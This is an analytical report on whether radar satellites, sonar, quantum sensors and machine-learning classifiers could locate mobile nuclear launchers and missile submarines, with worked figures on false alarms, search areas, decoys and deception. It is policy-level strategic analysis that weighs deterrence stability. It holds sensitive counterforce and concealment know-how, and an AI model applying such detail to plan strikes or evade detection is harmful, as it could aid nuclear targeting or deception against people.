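Persistent surveillance requires radar, which works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar uses its own motion to form detailed images of the ground. A second technique, ground moving target indication, finds vehicles by the small frequency shift their movement adds to the radar echo. This is difficult from orbit because the satellite moves roughly 700 times as fast as a launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour, so the vehicle's movement causes only a tiny part of the total shift. The technique also loses a launcher that parks, so an attacker would have to switch between the two techniques to follow a vehicle that stops and starts.

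In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office examined constellations of radar satellites that could find and track mobile launchers. Fetter and Sankaran report the results for the most capable option, which had 21 satellites and would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and a similar amount to operate for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area at 1-metre resolution for 20–40 per cent of the time, with an average response time of seven minutes. Under the most optimistic assumptions, it could have observed fairly fast vehicles for 40–67 per cent of the time. Raising average imaging coverage to 75 per cent would have required 88 satellites at 1-metre resolution, or 300 at 0.1 metre. Both were too expensive, because each extra satellite would have cost about $1 billion.

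Radar satellites have since become less expensive. By 2024 the Finnish company ICEYE had launched 18 small commercial ones, each weighing 85 kilograms and costing $5–10 million, with a resolution as fine as 0.25 metres. At least four other companies had announced similar constellations. But Fetter and Sankaran point out that these radars cover ground about 100 times more slowly than the ones in the CBO study, and about 10 times more slowly than Canada's much larger RADARSAT-2.

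That difference cancels most of the apparent saving. The rate at which a radar can search a wide area for moving vehicles is proportional to its transmitting power multiplied by the area of its antenna. In kilowatts times square metres, the CBO design comes to 400 and the ICEYE satellite to 4.1, so about 98 small satellites do the searching of one large one. At $5–10 million each, those 98 cost between $0.5 billion and $1 billion, against $1 billion for the large satellite. Matching the 88-satellite constellation would take about 8,600 of them, for $43–86 billion. (The comparison leaves out launch costs and mixes prices from different years.)

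A constellation of 98 small satellites spread around the globe also passes over any given place far more often than one large satellite does, which suits an attacker who already suspects a particular valley and wants to check it. Operating thousands of satellites is also now realistic, since SpaceX had more than 5,800 Starlink communications satellites working by April 2024. Fetter and Sankaran accept that hundreds or thousands of small radars could provide persistent coverage of the Earth's surface, though a government would have to be willing to pay for them.

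North Korea is a much smaller search area than Russia or China, but even there coverage has been patchy. According to *Developing the Direction of Military Space Capabilities in South Korea*, mountains and the curvature of the Earth prevent South Korea's reconnaissance aircraft from covering all of North Korea. Bowers and Hiim (2021), in *Conventional Counterforce Dilemmas*, write that a planned series of four radar satellites might give South Korea full, real-time coverage. This seems unlikely if the satellites work alone, because in the CBO figures 21 much larger radars would have imaged a given area at most 40 per cent of the time. Drones and more satellites would have to fill the gaps.

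### Telling a launcher from a lorry

Analysts or software must then find the launchers in the images. Armed forces have used machine learning for similar work since at least 2017, when the Pentagon started Project Maven, which picked out targets in drone footage from Iraq and Syria. Fetter and Sankaran also describe an American research effort on software that would search satellite images and other data for signs that North Korea or another opponent was preparing to launch a nuclear missile.

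Such software needs many pictures of real launchers to learn from, and these are scarce. Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson argued in 2019 that even the best software cannot make up for the shortage, since there are very few images of nuclear launchers compared with the vast number of images of commercial lorries. Kallenborn (2019), in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, replied that intelligence agencies collect images and signals that outsiders never see, so the public cannot judge how good the training data are. He also argued that software does not have to work alone, because analysts can check its findings against other images or send a drone to look again.

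Both points have some force. Secret collection can certainly add examples, but it gathers them mostly in peacetime, when crews may keep their best methods of concealment in reserve. Fetter and Sankaran expect that an opponent would not rehearse all its countermeasures in view of satellites. The attacker would then first meet some of them during the strike itself, with no time to retrain the software. (Decoys, disguise and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a classifier err, make this problem worse.)

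A US Air Force experiment shows how much worse a target-recognition program can perform when conditions change. Developers had trained the program on slanting views of one surface-to-surface missile, then tested it on views of several missiles from almost directly overhead. Fetter and Sankaran, drawing on a 2021 press report, write that the program was accurate about 25 per cent of the time but reported a success rate of 90 per cent.

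The claimed 90 per cent is more worrying than the actual 25 per cent. If both percentages refer to individual identifications, a commander who received 100 of them would expect 90 to be right, but only 25 would be. A leader told that the program was 25 per cent accurate would not base a first strike on it, but might do so if told 90 per cent and afraid of an attack. Horowitz expects such gaps early in the life of a technology, when users overestimate its effectiveness. This was one experimental program and later ones may do much better, but they will face the same problem. A classifier's stated confidence depends on its training data, and nobody has data from a real nuclear counterforce attack.

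### Why accurate software produces mostly false alarms

Even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms when its targets are rare. Suppose that 100 launchers are hidden among 100,000 vehicles of similar size, and that the software flags 95 per cent of the launchers and 1 per cent of everything else. It would flag 95 launchers and 999 of the 99,900 other vehicles, so fewer than 9 per cent of its 1,094 alerts would be correct.

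The attacker could hit every flagged vehicle, but that would take more than ten weapons for each launcher destroyed. It could instead have analysts check the alerts, as Kallenborn suggests. At one minute per alert, the checks would take one analyst about 18 hours and 50 analysts about 22 minutes, long enough for a moving launcher to travel about 15 kilometres.

The other remedy is to have the software examine each vehicle more than once. The table shows the results for two and three examinations, assuming the software's errors are independent each time.

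| Rule for accepting a target | Launchers found | False targets | Share of targets that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in a single look | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Flagged in both of two looks | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Flagged in at least two of three looks | 99 | 30 | 77% |
| Flagged in all three looks | 86 | 0.1 | More than 99% |

A strict rule eliminates almost all false targets but misses 14 launchers. The two-out-of-three rule finds nearly all the launchers and leaves a target list short enough to attack. If real errors followed this pattern, the rarity of launchers would be only a minor problem for a well-equipped attacker.

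Errors on repeated looks are probably not independent, because software tends to make the same mistake about the same object. Suppose that 200 of the 999 falsely flagged vehicles are a type of tanker lorry that the software misidentifies as a launcher every time, and that the five missed launchers stay under bridges or trees. The two-out-of-three rule then gives 95 launchers and about 219 false targets. Further looks can remove the random errors, but not the 200 tankers, and they won't reveal the five hidden launchers.

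Observing a vehicle with different kinds of sensors helps more than looking repeatedly with the same kind. A tanker that resembles a launcher from above may have a different radar echo, radio traffic or sound. Kallenborn notes that drones in a swarm could carry different sensors for this reason. But the sensors must observe the same vehicle. If the attacker loses track of the vehicle between looks, the second look can't be used to check the first alert, so independent confirmation depends on coverage that is hard to provide with satellites.

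Knowing where launchers usually operate also makes a larger share of alerts correct. Suppose years of observation show that 80 of the 100 launchers usually operate in a few districts, which contain only 2,000 other vehicles of similar size. A single look at those districts finds 76 launchers and produces 20 false alarms, so about four in five alerts are correct. But the attacker has not searched for the other 20 launchers, and an owner who notices that its crews have become predictable can send them somewhere else.

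The result depends heavily on how many similar objects there are for each launcher. Fetter and Sankaran give an example in which a false-alarm rate of only 0.01 per cent, a hundred times lower than the one used here, could still produce about 100 false targets for every true one. That implies about a million other vehicles for each launcher, compared with about a thousand in the calculation above. A thousand might suit a search of military areas, and a million a search of every road in a large country, especially if launchers look like ordinary lorries.

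### How delay enlarges the search area

Finding a launcher gives the attacker its position at one moment. The area in which it might be afterwards is at most

**A = π(vt)²**

where v is the launcher's speed and t the time since the last sighting. Doubling the delay quadruples the area. The table assumes a speed of 40 kilometres an hour and, for illustration, a nuclear warhead that disables a launcher anywhere within 3 kilometres.

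| Delay | Greatest distance travelled | Possible area | Warheads needed to cover it, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 4 km | 50 km² | 2 |
| 12 minutes | 8 km | 201 km² | 8 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,257 km² | 45 |

At a delay of 30 minutes, about the flight time of an intercontinental missile, an attack on 100 moving launchers would require at least 4,500 warheads. The launchers' dependence on roads reduces this number, because a heavy vehicle cannot cross every field or mountain. In a district with one road, a launcher's possible positions lie along a line whose length grows only in proportion to the delay. In a district with a dense road network, they come closer to filling the whole circle.

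Machine learning can shorten the time people and computers spend finding, checking and reporting a target. If automation cuts analysis from 20 minutes to two, and the weapon takes ten minutes to arrive, the total delay falls from 30 minutes to 12 and the area the launcher could have reached shrinks by a factor of about six. Faster analysis doesn't change the flight time, which accounts for nearly all of the remaining uncertainty about the launcher's location once analysis takes almost no time.

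An attacker could get around this by updating the weapon's aim in flight. Press explains that the United States generally does not let its nuclear weapons depend on outside signals because an enemy might jam or falsify them or use the receiver to attack the weapon, and because satellite navigation might not survive a nuclear war. Conventional missiles and drones can take updates more freely, and some could search for the launcher when they arrive. A disarming attack on moving launchers may therefore rely more on conventional weapons than in older theories of nuclear war. These weapons would have to be launched from nearby to arrive in time, which is feasible around North Korea but much less so for targets in the interior of Russia or China.

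South Korea has planned for such an attack with conventional weapons alone. Its "Kill Chain" is meant to destroy North Korean missiles when a launch appears imminent. Bowers and Hiim report that the original plan allowed 30 minutes from detecting preparations to destroying the launcher. But in 2018 the vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff said that North Korea could launch a ballistic missile in about 12 minutes. On those figures, even if South Korea detected preparations as soon as they began, its strike would arrive about 18 minutes after the launch.

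The number of targets adds to the problem. South Korean lawmakers have suggested that North Korea has as many as 200 launchers and more than 1,000 missiles. Estimates of its nuclear warheads range from 30 to 100, but South Korea could not easily tell which missiles carried them, so it would probably have to attack every missile. Bowers and Hiim calculate that South Korea's F-15K aircraft could deliver 86 Taurus cruise missiles in a first strike. South Korea also has a large force of ground-launched missiles, though it is unclear whether it has enough launchers to fire them quickly. North Korea has built thousands of hardened underground shelters, some apparently for missiles.

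The shorter timeline puts pressure on South Korea to strike before a missile is ready to fire. Striking that early means acting on weaker evidence, and it gives North Korea a reason to fire sooner. Machine learning would relieve some of this pressure on both governments if it detected preparations earlier without more false alarms, but not if it only sped up the response to ambiguous signs.

Delay matters much less if the launchers have not left their bases. Many stay in garrison in peacetime, at locations the attacker knows. Fetter and Sankaran warn that satellites able to detect preparations for dispersal could create a window for a pre-emptive strike, even if nobody could track the launchers after they left. In a crisis, the owner would want to move its launchers before an attack, and the attacker would feel pressure to strike before they dispersed.

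### How many launchers escape

Suppose an attacker overcomes all these difficulties and has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers. On average, five would survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. To have an even chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of 99.3 per cent against each launcher.

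If each launcher carries one warhead, and failed communications and missile defences cause the same losses as in the earlier example, about four warheads reach the attacker. That would be enough to deter a strike in most political disputes, though perhaps not by a leader who expected the other side to fire first.

Kallenborn suggests that an attacker would not need to know where the launchers are every day, because a short period in which it could locate them all might be enough. If the attacker knows the position of any given launcher 90 per cent of the time, it knows the positions of 10 independent launchers at once about 35 per cent of the time. With 100 launchers, the figure falls to less than 0.003 per cent, or about 14 minutes a year. Small forces are therefore much more exposed, and a large force is exposed mainly when its launchers stop behaving independently, for example when most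 return to base for maintenance.

The attacker would also have to recognise the opportunity. Software that had mistaken 20 tankers for launchers might report that it had located the entire force. A cautious leader would question the report but could test it only by attacking. The missiles' owner, meanwhile, could not rule out that the opportunity existed. Kallenborn notes that the owner might disperse its forces to be safe, and that the other side might read this as preparation for an attack.

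Fetter and Sankaran judge that technologically mature and determined states can currently offset any new vulnerability. The calculations here mostly support that judgment for Russia and China, because both countries are large and an attacker needs near-perfect success at every step. A small arsenal in a small country with hostile forces close to its borders has less margin of safety, and Lieber and Press's warning is more convincing in that case.

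### Launcher hunts in wartime

No one has hunted nuclear-armed launchers in a war, but several air forces have hunted conventional ones. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft searched the Iraqi desert for the vehicles that were firing Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, but the launcher crews drove off after firing. The National Interest's *What the Great Scud Hunt Tells About a War With North Korea* describes the hunt as a failure that showed how easily an attacker can overestimate the damage it has done. From the air, a burning lorry can look much like a burning launcher, so aircrews can mistakenly report that they have destroyed launchers.

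That war is a dated test of the technology. The National Interest acknowledges that aircraft in 1991 had poorer sensors and slower communications, and that there were no drones that could survey large areas cheaply. It also notes that North Korea has far more mobile launchers than Iraq had, and says they could probably survive the opening days of a war. An attacker in a conventional campaign could keep looking for them after that, but a nuclear war might last only those first few days.

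The wars against Iran in 2025 and 2026 are closer to present conditions. The attackers had drones and modern satellites, and by 2026 the Pentagon was using AI to support intelligence analysis and planning. They also controlled the air to a degree that no attacker could expect over Russia or China at the start of a war, so their aircraft could stay near suspected launch areas and strike when a vehicle appeared. These wars are therefore better evidence of how well armed forces can find launchers under favourable conditions than of how well they could do so in a surprise attack through intact air defences.

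The number of Iranian launchers destroyed is disputed, which affects estimates of s. One side might count a launcher trapped in a blocked tunnel as destroyed, although its owner could dig it out a week later. Decoys and ordinary lorries can inflate the total, which analysts have to divide by an estimate of the pre-war force. If an attacker reports 300 launchers destroyed out of 400, s appears to be 25 per cent. If 60 of the 300 were not launchers and the country had 480, s is actually 50 per cent.

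Even an exact count would not directly show how well a nuclear first strike would work. A launcher reveals its position by firing, and in a conventional war the attacker can tolerate that launch. The attacker can also spend several weeks learning which shelters the crews use, correcting its software and trying again. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power has to find the launchers before any of them fires, and has one chance to do it.

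## Finding missile submarines

Ballistic missile submarines are harder to find than mobile launchers. They can stay submerged for months, and the light and radar waves that reveal a launcher on a road do not travel far through seawater. The main weakness of a submarine force is that it has few boats. An attacker may have to find a hundred mobile launchers but only five submarines, or even one.

Submarines in port add little to survivability. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, assumes that satellites can detect any submarine that is in harbour or on the surface. If a country has eight submarines, each carrying the same number of warheads, and keeps five at sea, an attacker who destroys the three in port leaves it with 62.5 per cent of its warheads (s = 0.625). To reduce s further, the attacker would have to find submarines at sea.

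### Why detection ranges are short

Sound carries much farther underwater than light or radio. A nuclear submarine's machinery and propeller make noise continuously, and passive sonar, a set of underwater microphones, can detect this noise without revealing its own position. But engineers have spent decades making submarines quieter. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic. Stefanick mentions the accident to show how hard such submarines are to detect even at close range.

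Detection range depends heavily on the submarine's speed. In 2021, Chinese researchers calculated how far away two American listening systems could detect Chinese submarines near the Miyako Strait, between Okinawa and Miyako Island. Stefanick reproduces their results.

| Listening system | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Array towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Large array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

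The researchers predicted these values from the systems' specifications and a model of how sound travels there, rather than measuring them in an exercise. Missile submarines on patrol normally move slowly, so the first column is the relevant one.

The wide spread within each cell comes from variation in ocean conditions. In the deep centre of the South China Sea, background noise can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, its strength falls with the square of the distance, so a hundredfold rise in noise would cut the detection range to a tenth. East of Hainan Island, a small change in direction can change how much sound is lost on its way to a sonar by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Detection is also getting harder in some places. Shipping has recently been increasing noise in the Barents Sea, where Russian boats patrol, about tenfold per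 decade. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) calculates that warming is shortening acoustic detection ranges in most of the areas it models.

Active sonar sends a pulse of sound and detects the echo, so it works even against a silent submarine. However, the submarine can usually detect the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can detect the echo, which lets it avoid the searcher. A navy can reduce this problem by placing receivers away from the transmitter, because the receivers make no sound and the submarine cannot tell where they are. Detection ranges are still modest. A 10-kilohertz active sonar in the Yellow Sea, for example, reaches about 3.5 to 5 kilometres, depending on the season and the sonar's depth.

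### Magnetic fields, wakes and lasers

A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and a detector can register the distortion at about one kilometre. New quantum magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields through their effects on atoms, have prompted claims of ranges up to six kilometres. The signal falls with the cube of the distance, so going from one kilometre to six would take a sensor 216 times as sensitive. In the thesis *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, Coy (2025) points out that a tenfold gain in sensitivity would only slightly more than double the range. Software would also have to distinguish the submarine's signal from natural variations in the field.

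Press reports can make such sensors sound more threatening than their specifications suggest. 19FortyFive, repeating a *South China Morning Post* story, describes a rubidium-based magnetometer designed by a team at a Chinese state aerospace company. The design addresses the blind zones that ordinary magnetic detectors have at low latitudes, such as in the South China Sea. But its reported sensitivity only matches that of a system NATO allies already use. Even if the report is accurate, the sensor would work in more places but would not detect submarines from much farther away. CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare* also questions claims that quantum radar will be a "submarine killer", because quantum radar has limited range and is sensitive to noise.

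Radar satellites might instead detect the surface waves a submarine makes. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a shallow, fast-moving submarine makes waves with an amplitude of 0.1 to 0.2 metres. A satellite might detect these if it concentrated its radar on one small area, but its operators would already need to know where to look. When the radar scans a wide area, its resolution is about ten times worse. A submarine moving at 5 knots (9 kilometres an hour) at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable surface waves, and a missile submarine can patrol that way for weeks.

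Lasers have a similar problem with scale. China's planned Guanlan ocean-science mission would shine a laser into the upper ocean from orbit, and its scientists drew much attention abroad by talking of a "transparent ocean". Stefanick estimates that such a satellite, moving at 7,000 metres a second, would need about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a hull ten metres wide three times as it passed over. The laser would have to produce around two kilowatts, and it could not detect anything through cloud, which covers the Taiwan Strait 50 to nearly 80 per cent of the time. Any other object ten metres across would also register as a contact.

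### What machine learning adds

Machine learning may allow a navy to recognise fainter submarine noise. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) compared the main technologies in the debate, including quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics. He found that only AI processing of passive sonar could improve detection, and he expects the improvement to be gradual.

Rare targets cause the same false-alarm problem at sea as on land, because a sonar computer checks for a submarine's signal thousands or even millions of times an hour. Operators can raise the detection threshold to remove false contacts, but they then miss faint submarines. Better software eases this trade-off. If it could recognise a signal a quarter as strong without producing more false alarms, the detection range would double, on the same simple assumption about how sound spreads. Noise in some seasons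 could reduce the range by more than the software increases it.

Published work supports modest expectations for machine learning in sonar. Stefanick reports that neural networks, the layered programs behind most current machine learning, can outperform older classifiers at particular sonar tasks when they have enough training data. They have done best when combined with models of ocean physics. But they perform worse when the signal is weak compared with the noise, and Stefanick knows of no comprehensive analysis of how well they perform as noise and sound propagation change from place to place. High accuracy on one collection of recordings is therefore weak evidence that a network would work in unfamiliar water.

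Submarines are also hard to identify once detected. Finabel (2026), a body that promotes cooperation between European armies, notes that passive sonar cannot reliably distinguish missile submarines from other submarines, and that active sonar is usually even worse at it. A hunter may have to investigate an attack submarine, or a neutral country's boat, before resuming the search.

Software can also combine data from many sensors. It works best with raw data, because several signals too weak to count as detections may together reveal a moving object. But raw data take far more capacity to transmit than a short contact report, and underwater links have little. Designers therefore have to choose between sending all the data over a slow link and having each sensor detect objects on its own, which loses some of the weak signals.

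### How a random search works

Once a missile submarine has disappeared into a large patrol area, the standard model of a search for it is

**P = 1 − exp(−wvt/A)**

where P is the chance of detecting the submarine, w the width of the strip that a searcher sweeps, v the searcher's speed, t the duration of the search and A the area in which the submarine may be. The sweep width is twice the detection range, because a searcher covers both sides of its track. With several searchers, wvt is multiplied by their number.

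The product wvt is the area swept. If the submarine stayed still and the searchers never covered the same water twice, the chance of finding it would be the area swept divided by A. A moving submarine can enter water that the searchers have already covered, so some of their effort is wasted, and the wasted share grows as the search continues. P therefore approaches 100 per cent but never reaches it.

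Take 100 searchers, each travelling at 20 kilometres an hour for one day in an area of 1,000,000 square kilometres.

| Case | Sweep width | Total area swept | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 km | 480,000 km² | 38% |
| Better sonar doubles the width | 20 km | 960,000 km² | 62% |
| A quieter submarine halves the original width | 5 km | 240,000 km² | 21% |

The formula favours the searcher because it assumes that every submarine inside the swept strip is detected, that there are no false alarms and that the submarine does not try to evade the search. American missile submarines can patrol within an area of tens of millions of square kilometres. If that area were 30 million square kilometres, the 100 searchers in the first row would have less than a 2 per cent chance of detecting a given submarine in a day.

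Prior information can greatly reduce A. Kallenborn gives the example of an observer who sees a submarine leave its base in Washington State. If a submarine leaves a straight coast at 10 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere in about 90,000 square kilometres of sea after one day. The 100 searchers would be almost certain to find it in another day if that area did not grow during the search. After ten days the possible area is about 9 million square kilometres, and their chance of finding it in a day falls to about 5 per cent. Planners can slow this loss of information with Bayesian search, which involves simulating many possible routes and changing the weight of each one as new evidence arrives. Machine learning may help them judge which routes are likely, but it has little to learn from if the captain avoids habits.

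Stefanick applies the same kind of calculation to a war. He assumes that ten American attack submarines, each with a sweep width of 20 kilometres and a speed of 10 kilometres an hour, hunt five Chinese or Russian missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres of sea. The hunters know which part of the sea each missile submarine patrols, and nobody interferes with the search. If the missile submarines stayed still, a complete search would take 63 days. If they moved, the hunters would need about 180 days to have a 95 per cent chance of finding any given one. After 60 days, the chance of having found all five would be only about 10 per cent.

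False alarms would lengthen the search. If each hunter met one false contact every ten hours of searching and spent five hours checking it, the search would take about 50% longer, or 270 days instead of 180.

### From one detection to tracking every boat

A disarming strike requires the attacker to know where every missile submarine is at the moment of attack. Finding a submarine weeks earlier is of little use if the attacker has since lost track of it.

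The United States came close to this in the Cold War. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that the navy knew which Soviet missile submarines were in port and had attack submarines following those at sea. Following them depended on American boats being much quieter than Soviet ones, an advantage that Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain over Russia or China. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not reliably its distance. To work that out, the pursuing submarine has to manoeuvre and take bearings from several positions, which usually means moving faster than its target without becoming loud enough for the target to notice.

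A hunter can avoid a random search by following missile submarines from port, but their owner can place sensors near its ports and have the submarines pass over them, so that any pursuer comes within range. The CIA called the removal of such pursuers "delousing". The owner can also detect hunters searching farther out. If a hunter would find a missile submarine once every 100 days on average, and the owner's sensors would find the hunter once every 25 days, the owner has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the other side first.

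The number of attack submarines available to hunt missile submarines is limited too. The United States had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in service in 2022. In a war over Taiwan, it would also want them to sink Chinese ships and protect its aircraft carriers.

### Could uncrewed vehicles replace the hunters?

Uncrewed underwater vehicles could solve the shortage if they were able to follow a missile submarine for weeks, because a navy might buy hundreds of them for the price of a few submarines. Some already hunt for mines autonomously by following planned search patterns, but following a submarine is a different task, and the first obstacle is energy.

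A Chinese study of a large uncrewed vehicle with a hydrogen–oxygen power system calculated a range of 560 kilometres at 19 kilometres an hour, or about 2,780 kilometres at 9.3. It would last about 29 hours at the higher speed and 12 days at the lower. If the 100 searchers in the random-search example were vehicles of this kind, they would run out of energy soon after their first day. Diesel engines give a longer range but are noisy. A small reactor would solve the energy problem, but Stefanick thinks a quiet nuclear-powered vehicle would cost nearly as much as an attack submarine and do less.

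Vehicles could overcome their limited endurance by trailing the submarine in relay, but nobody knows where it will go, so replacements would have to wait everywhere it might go. Stefanick assumes that vehicles could signal to each other by sound over 10 kilometres. He considers that range generous and thinks the submarine could probably detect the signals. With one vehicle every 10 kilometres across 10 million square kilometres, the relay would need about 100,000 vehicles on station, plus many more in transit or under repair. Better autonomy would not reduce that number, which depends on how far the vehicles can communicate.

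A country that operates missile submarines faces fewer of these difficulties near its own coast. Its vehicles travel short distances, can recharge at seabed stations and can use noisy active sonar because they do not need to hide. Its fixed sensors also record local waters continuously, which makes them better suited to machine learning than a hunter's sensors in unfamiliar seas. Stefanick therefore expects advances in sensing and autonomy to help protect missile submarines sooner than they help anyone attack them.

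### The transparent-ocean dispute

Predictions that technology will make the sea transparent go back to the 1970s and 1980s, according to British Pugwash's *Impact of Emerging Technologies on the Future of SSBNs*. They have returned with cheap sensors and machine learning. In *Transparent Oceans?*, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues asked from scientific first principles whether future technology would expose missile submarines, and warned that countering detection may become impossible. Brixey-Williams (2020), in *Prospects for Game-Changers in Detection Technology*, points to growing numbers of sensor platforms, better signal processing and easier persistent observation. Asia Times reports that David Stupples, a British engineering professor, expects the sea to become transparent as early as the mid-2030s and compares the change to what radar did for the sky.

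China's plans give these forecasts some support. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that China was partway through perhaps the most consequential expansion of undersea military power since the Cold War. Small Wars Journal describes China's Transparent Ocean initiative as a seabed-to-space monitoring system intended partly to track submarines in the South China Sea. Some Chinese articles claim that such a system could reduce the survivability of enemy submarines to 5 per cent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, replied that this would require several layers of connected active and passive sensors, and presumably a lot of data on the target submarines' signatures.

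The two sides disagree partly because they have different seas in mind. A state can cover a few hundred thousand square kilometres near its own coast with seabed arrays, aircraft and cables to shore. Covering the Atlantic and Pacific in the same way would take many times more sensors and put the data links within an enemy's reach. A dense Chinese network in the South China Sea would make China's own missile submarines safer by threatening foreign attack submarines there, but it would do little to locate an American missile submarine thousands of kilometres away.

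Forecasters also tend to count improvements in sensing but overlook quieter submarines, noisier seas and countermeasures. Sanchez considers it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will emerge in the coming decades, and Stefanick reaches a similar conclusion for at least the next 20 years. Both judgments could be wrong if someone found a new signal that carried for hundreds of kilometres, or developed one in secret. However, Stefanick argues that an ocean-wide surveillance system would need so many sensors and communication links that other governments would notice it being built and have time to respond.

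### Choke points and small fleets

Fleets whose submarines must pass through a strait are more exposed, because a searcher can monitor the strait instead of the whole ocean. The Miyako Strait, the main route from China's northern seas to the Philippine Sea, is about 250 kilometres wide. Two seabed arrays could just span it if each had a detection range of 63 kilometres, but it would take 25 arrays with a range of 5 kilometres. Both ranges come from the Chinese predictions for a slow submarine, so a navy that wanted reliable coverage would have to build for the shorter one.

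Such a barrier detects a submarine as it passes, but the area where the submarine might be then grows again with every hour. The barrier is also a fixed target. For instance, Russia has developed specialised means of disrupting the sensor networks that Norway operates in the Norwegian Sea.

China and Russia can avoid the straits by keeping their boats in "bastions", seas near home protected by aircraft, ships, mines and seabed sensors. This limits where the boats can patrol but makes searching for them dangerous. Protecting a bastion also uses forces that could be deployed elsewhere, and boats may still have reasons to leave, such as complicating an opponent's missile defences. The United States relies instead on distance and quietness, and its missile submarines patrol largely without escorts.

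The number of boats at sea matters as much as their location. If an attacker can follow any given submarine 90 per cent of the time, as in the example of the launchers, it knows the positions of five independent boats at once only about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for a single boat. Britain and France depend on very few boats on patrol, so a breakthrough against a single submarine would matter far more to them than to the United States. British Pugwash (2016) reported wide agreement in a 2016 discussion among British experts that new technologies posed no immediate threat to the British fleet, although many participants preferred to speak of "potential vulnerability" rather than take invulnerability for granted.

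In most of the calculations here, an attacker has little chance of disarming a submarine fleet in a surprise attack, but a conventional war could give it months to find the boats. In Stefanick's example, the hunters would find an average of about three of the five boats in 60 days if nobody stopped them. A navy might hunt missile submarines without intending to weaken the other side's deterrent, because it cannot reliably distinguish them from attack submarines by sonar. The submarines' owner would then see s fall during a limited war, and its opponent's threshold for pre-emption fall with it.

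## Decoys, disguise and deceived classifiers

An attacker with good pictures of a district still has to work out which vehicles carry missiles. The owner can make this harder by using decoys or disguising its launchers. Machine learning can help the owner design decoys, radio signals and surface patterns that the attacker's classifiers get wrong. If concealment improves faster than detection, s rises again, and a force that had become vulnerable regains its ability to retaliate.

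### 300 warheads against 1,000 objects

Suppose a state has 100 launchers and 900 decoys. An attacker has found all 1,000 objects and has 300 warheads, each certain to destroy its target. If the attacker cannot tell launchers from decoys, it has to choose at random. It hits 30 per cent of the objects, so about 70 launchers survive.

If the attacker has a classifier that keeps 90 per cent of the launchers and rejects 80 per cent of the decoys, the target list shrinks to 90 launchers and 180 decoys. The attacker can hit everything on it, and about 10 launchers survive. If better decoys cut the rejection rate to 20 per cent, the list grows to 810 objects and about 67 launchers survive. In the last two rows of the table, the launchers are also disguised, so the classifier keeps only half of them. The attacker fires any spare warheads at randomly chosen objects that are not on the list.

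| Case | Launchers on the list | Decoys on the list | Share of the list the attacker can hit | Launchers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 100 | 900 | 30% | 70 |
| Good classifier | 90 | 180 | 100% | 10 |
| Same classifier, better decoys | 90 | 720 | 37% | 67 |
| Same classifier, disguised launchers | 50 | 180 | 100% | 45 |
| Better decoys and disguised launchers | 50 | 720 | 39% | 81 |

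The number of surviving launchers rises quickly once the target list is longer than the stock of warheads. About 10 launchers survive if the classifier rejects 80 per cent of the decoys, but 25 survive if it rejects 70 per cent, because the list then has 360 objects. A modest improvement in the decoys can therefore more than double the number of launchers left to retaliate.

In the last row, the attacker would do better choosing targets at random than following the classifier, though it would discover this only when the missiles arrived. With random choice, 70 launchers would survive. With the classifier, 81 would survive, because 80 per cent of the decoys end up on the list but only 50 per cent of the launchers.

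Assuming that each warhead is certain to destroy one target also favors the attacker if the launchers are moving. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, report that an attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads, arriving after a ten-minute flight, to cover one mobile launcher. At that rate, 300 warheads would cover only 100 objects. Even with the good classifier's list of 270, the attacker would leave 67 launchers uncovered, as long as the decoys moved too.

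### Making launchers and decoys look alike

A decoy has to match a launcher in every way the attacker can observe. The right outline may be enough in a single photograph, but radar also responds to metal surfaces and edges, and a thermal camera responds to a warm engine. An attacker who watches for weeks can check whether the vehicle ever moves, leaves tracks or returns to base for maintenance. A decoy that passes all these tests costs more than a painted dummy, so the owner can afford fewer of them.

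Anti-simulation makes the real launcher look ordinary, or even like a decoy. Missile designers use the same term for disguising a warhead as a decoy. One Soviet project was to carry a missile in what looked like a goods lorry. Such a launcher hides among all the lorries in the country instead of a few hundred military vehicles, which greatly increases the attacker's false alarms. Anti-simulation also makes good decoys easier to build, because a decoy only has to copy a plain box if every launcher travels inside one.

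A nuclear missile normally travels with guards and support vehicles, which would make a launcher disguised as a goods lorry look unusual. Removing the escort makes theft and accidents more likely. The disguise could also fail for every launcher at once if an attacker learns what it looks like, perhaps from one defector.

### False signals

Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argue in *Military Deception* that deception could become the most important military use of AI. They attribute its limited past role partly to poor organisation. In the Second World War, British planners persuaded Germany to expect an invasion at the Pas-de-Calais instead of Normandy, but they worked about as informally as students preparing a hoax. Commanders have also hesitated to spend resources on deception because a trick the enemy sees through is worse than none.

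Software can now make deception more systematic. In a generative adversarial network, one program produces fakes while another tries to tell them from real examples, and each improves in response to the other. These networks have produced photorealistic pictures of people who do not exist. Geist and Blumenthal expect that engineers could adapt the networks to imitate sensor readings of important military targets.

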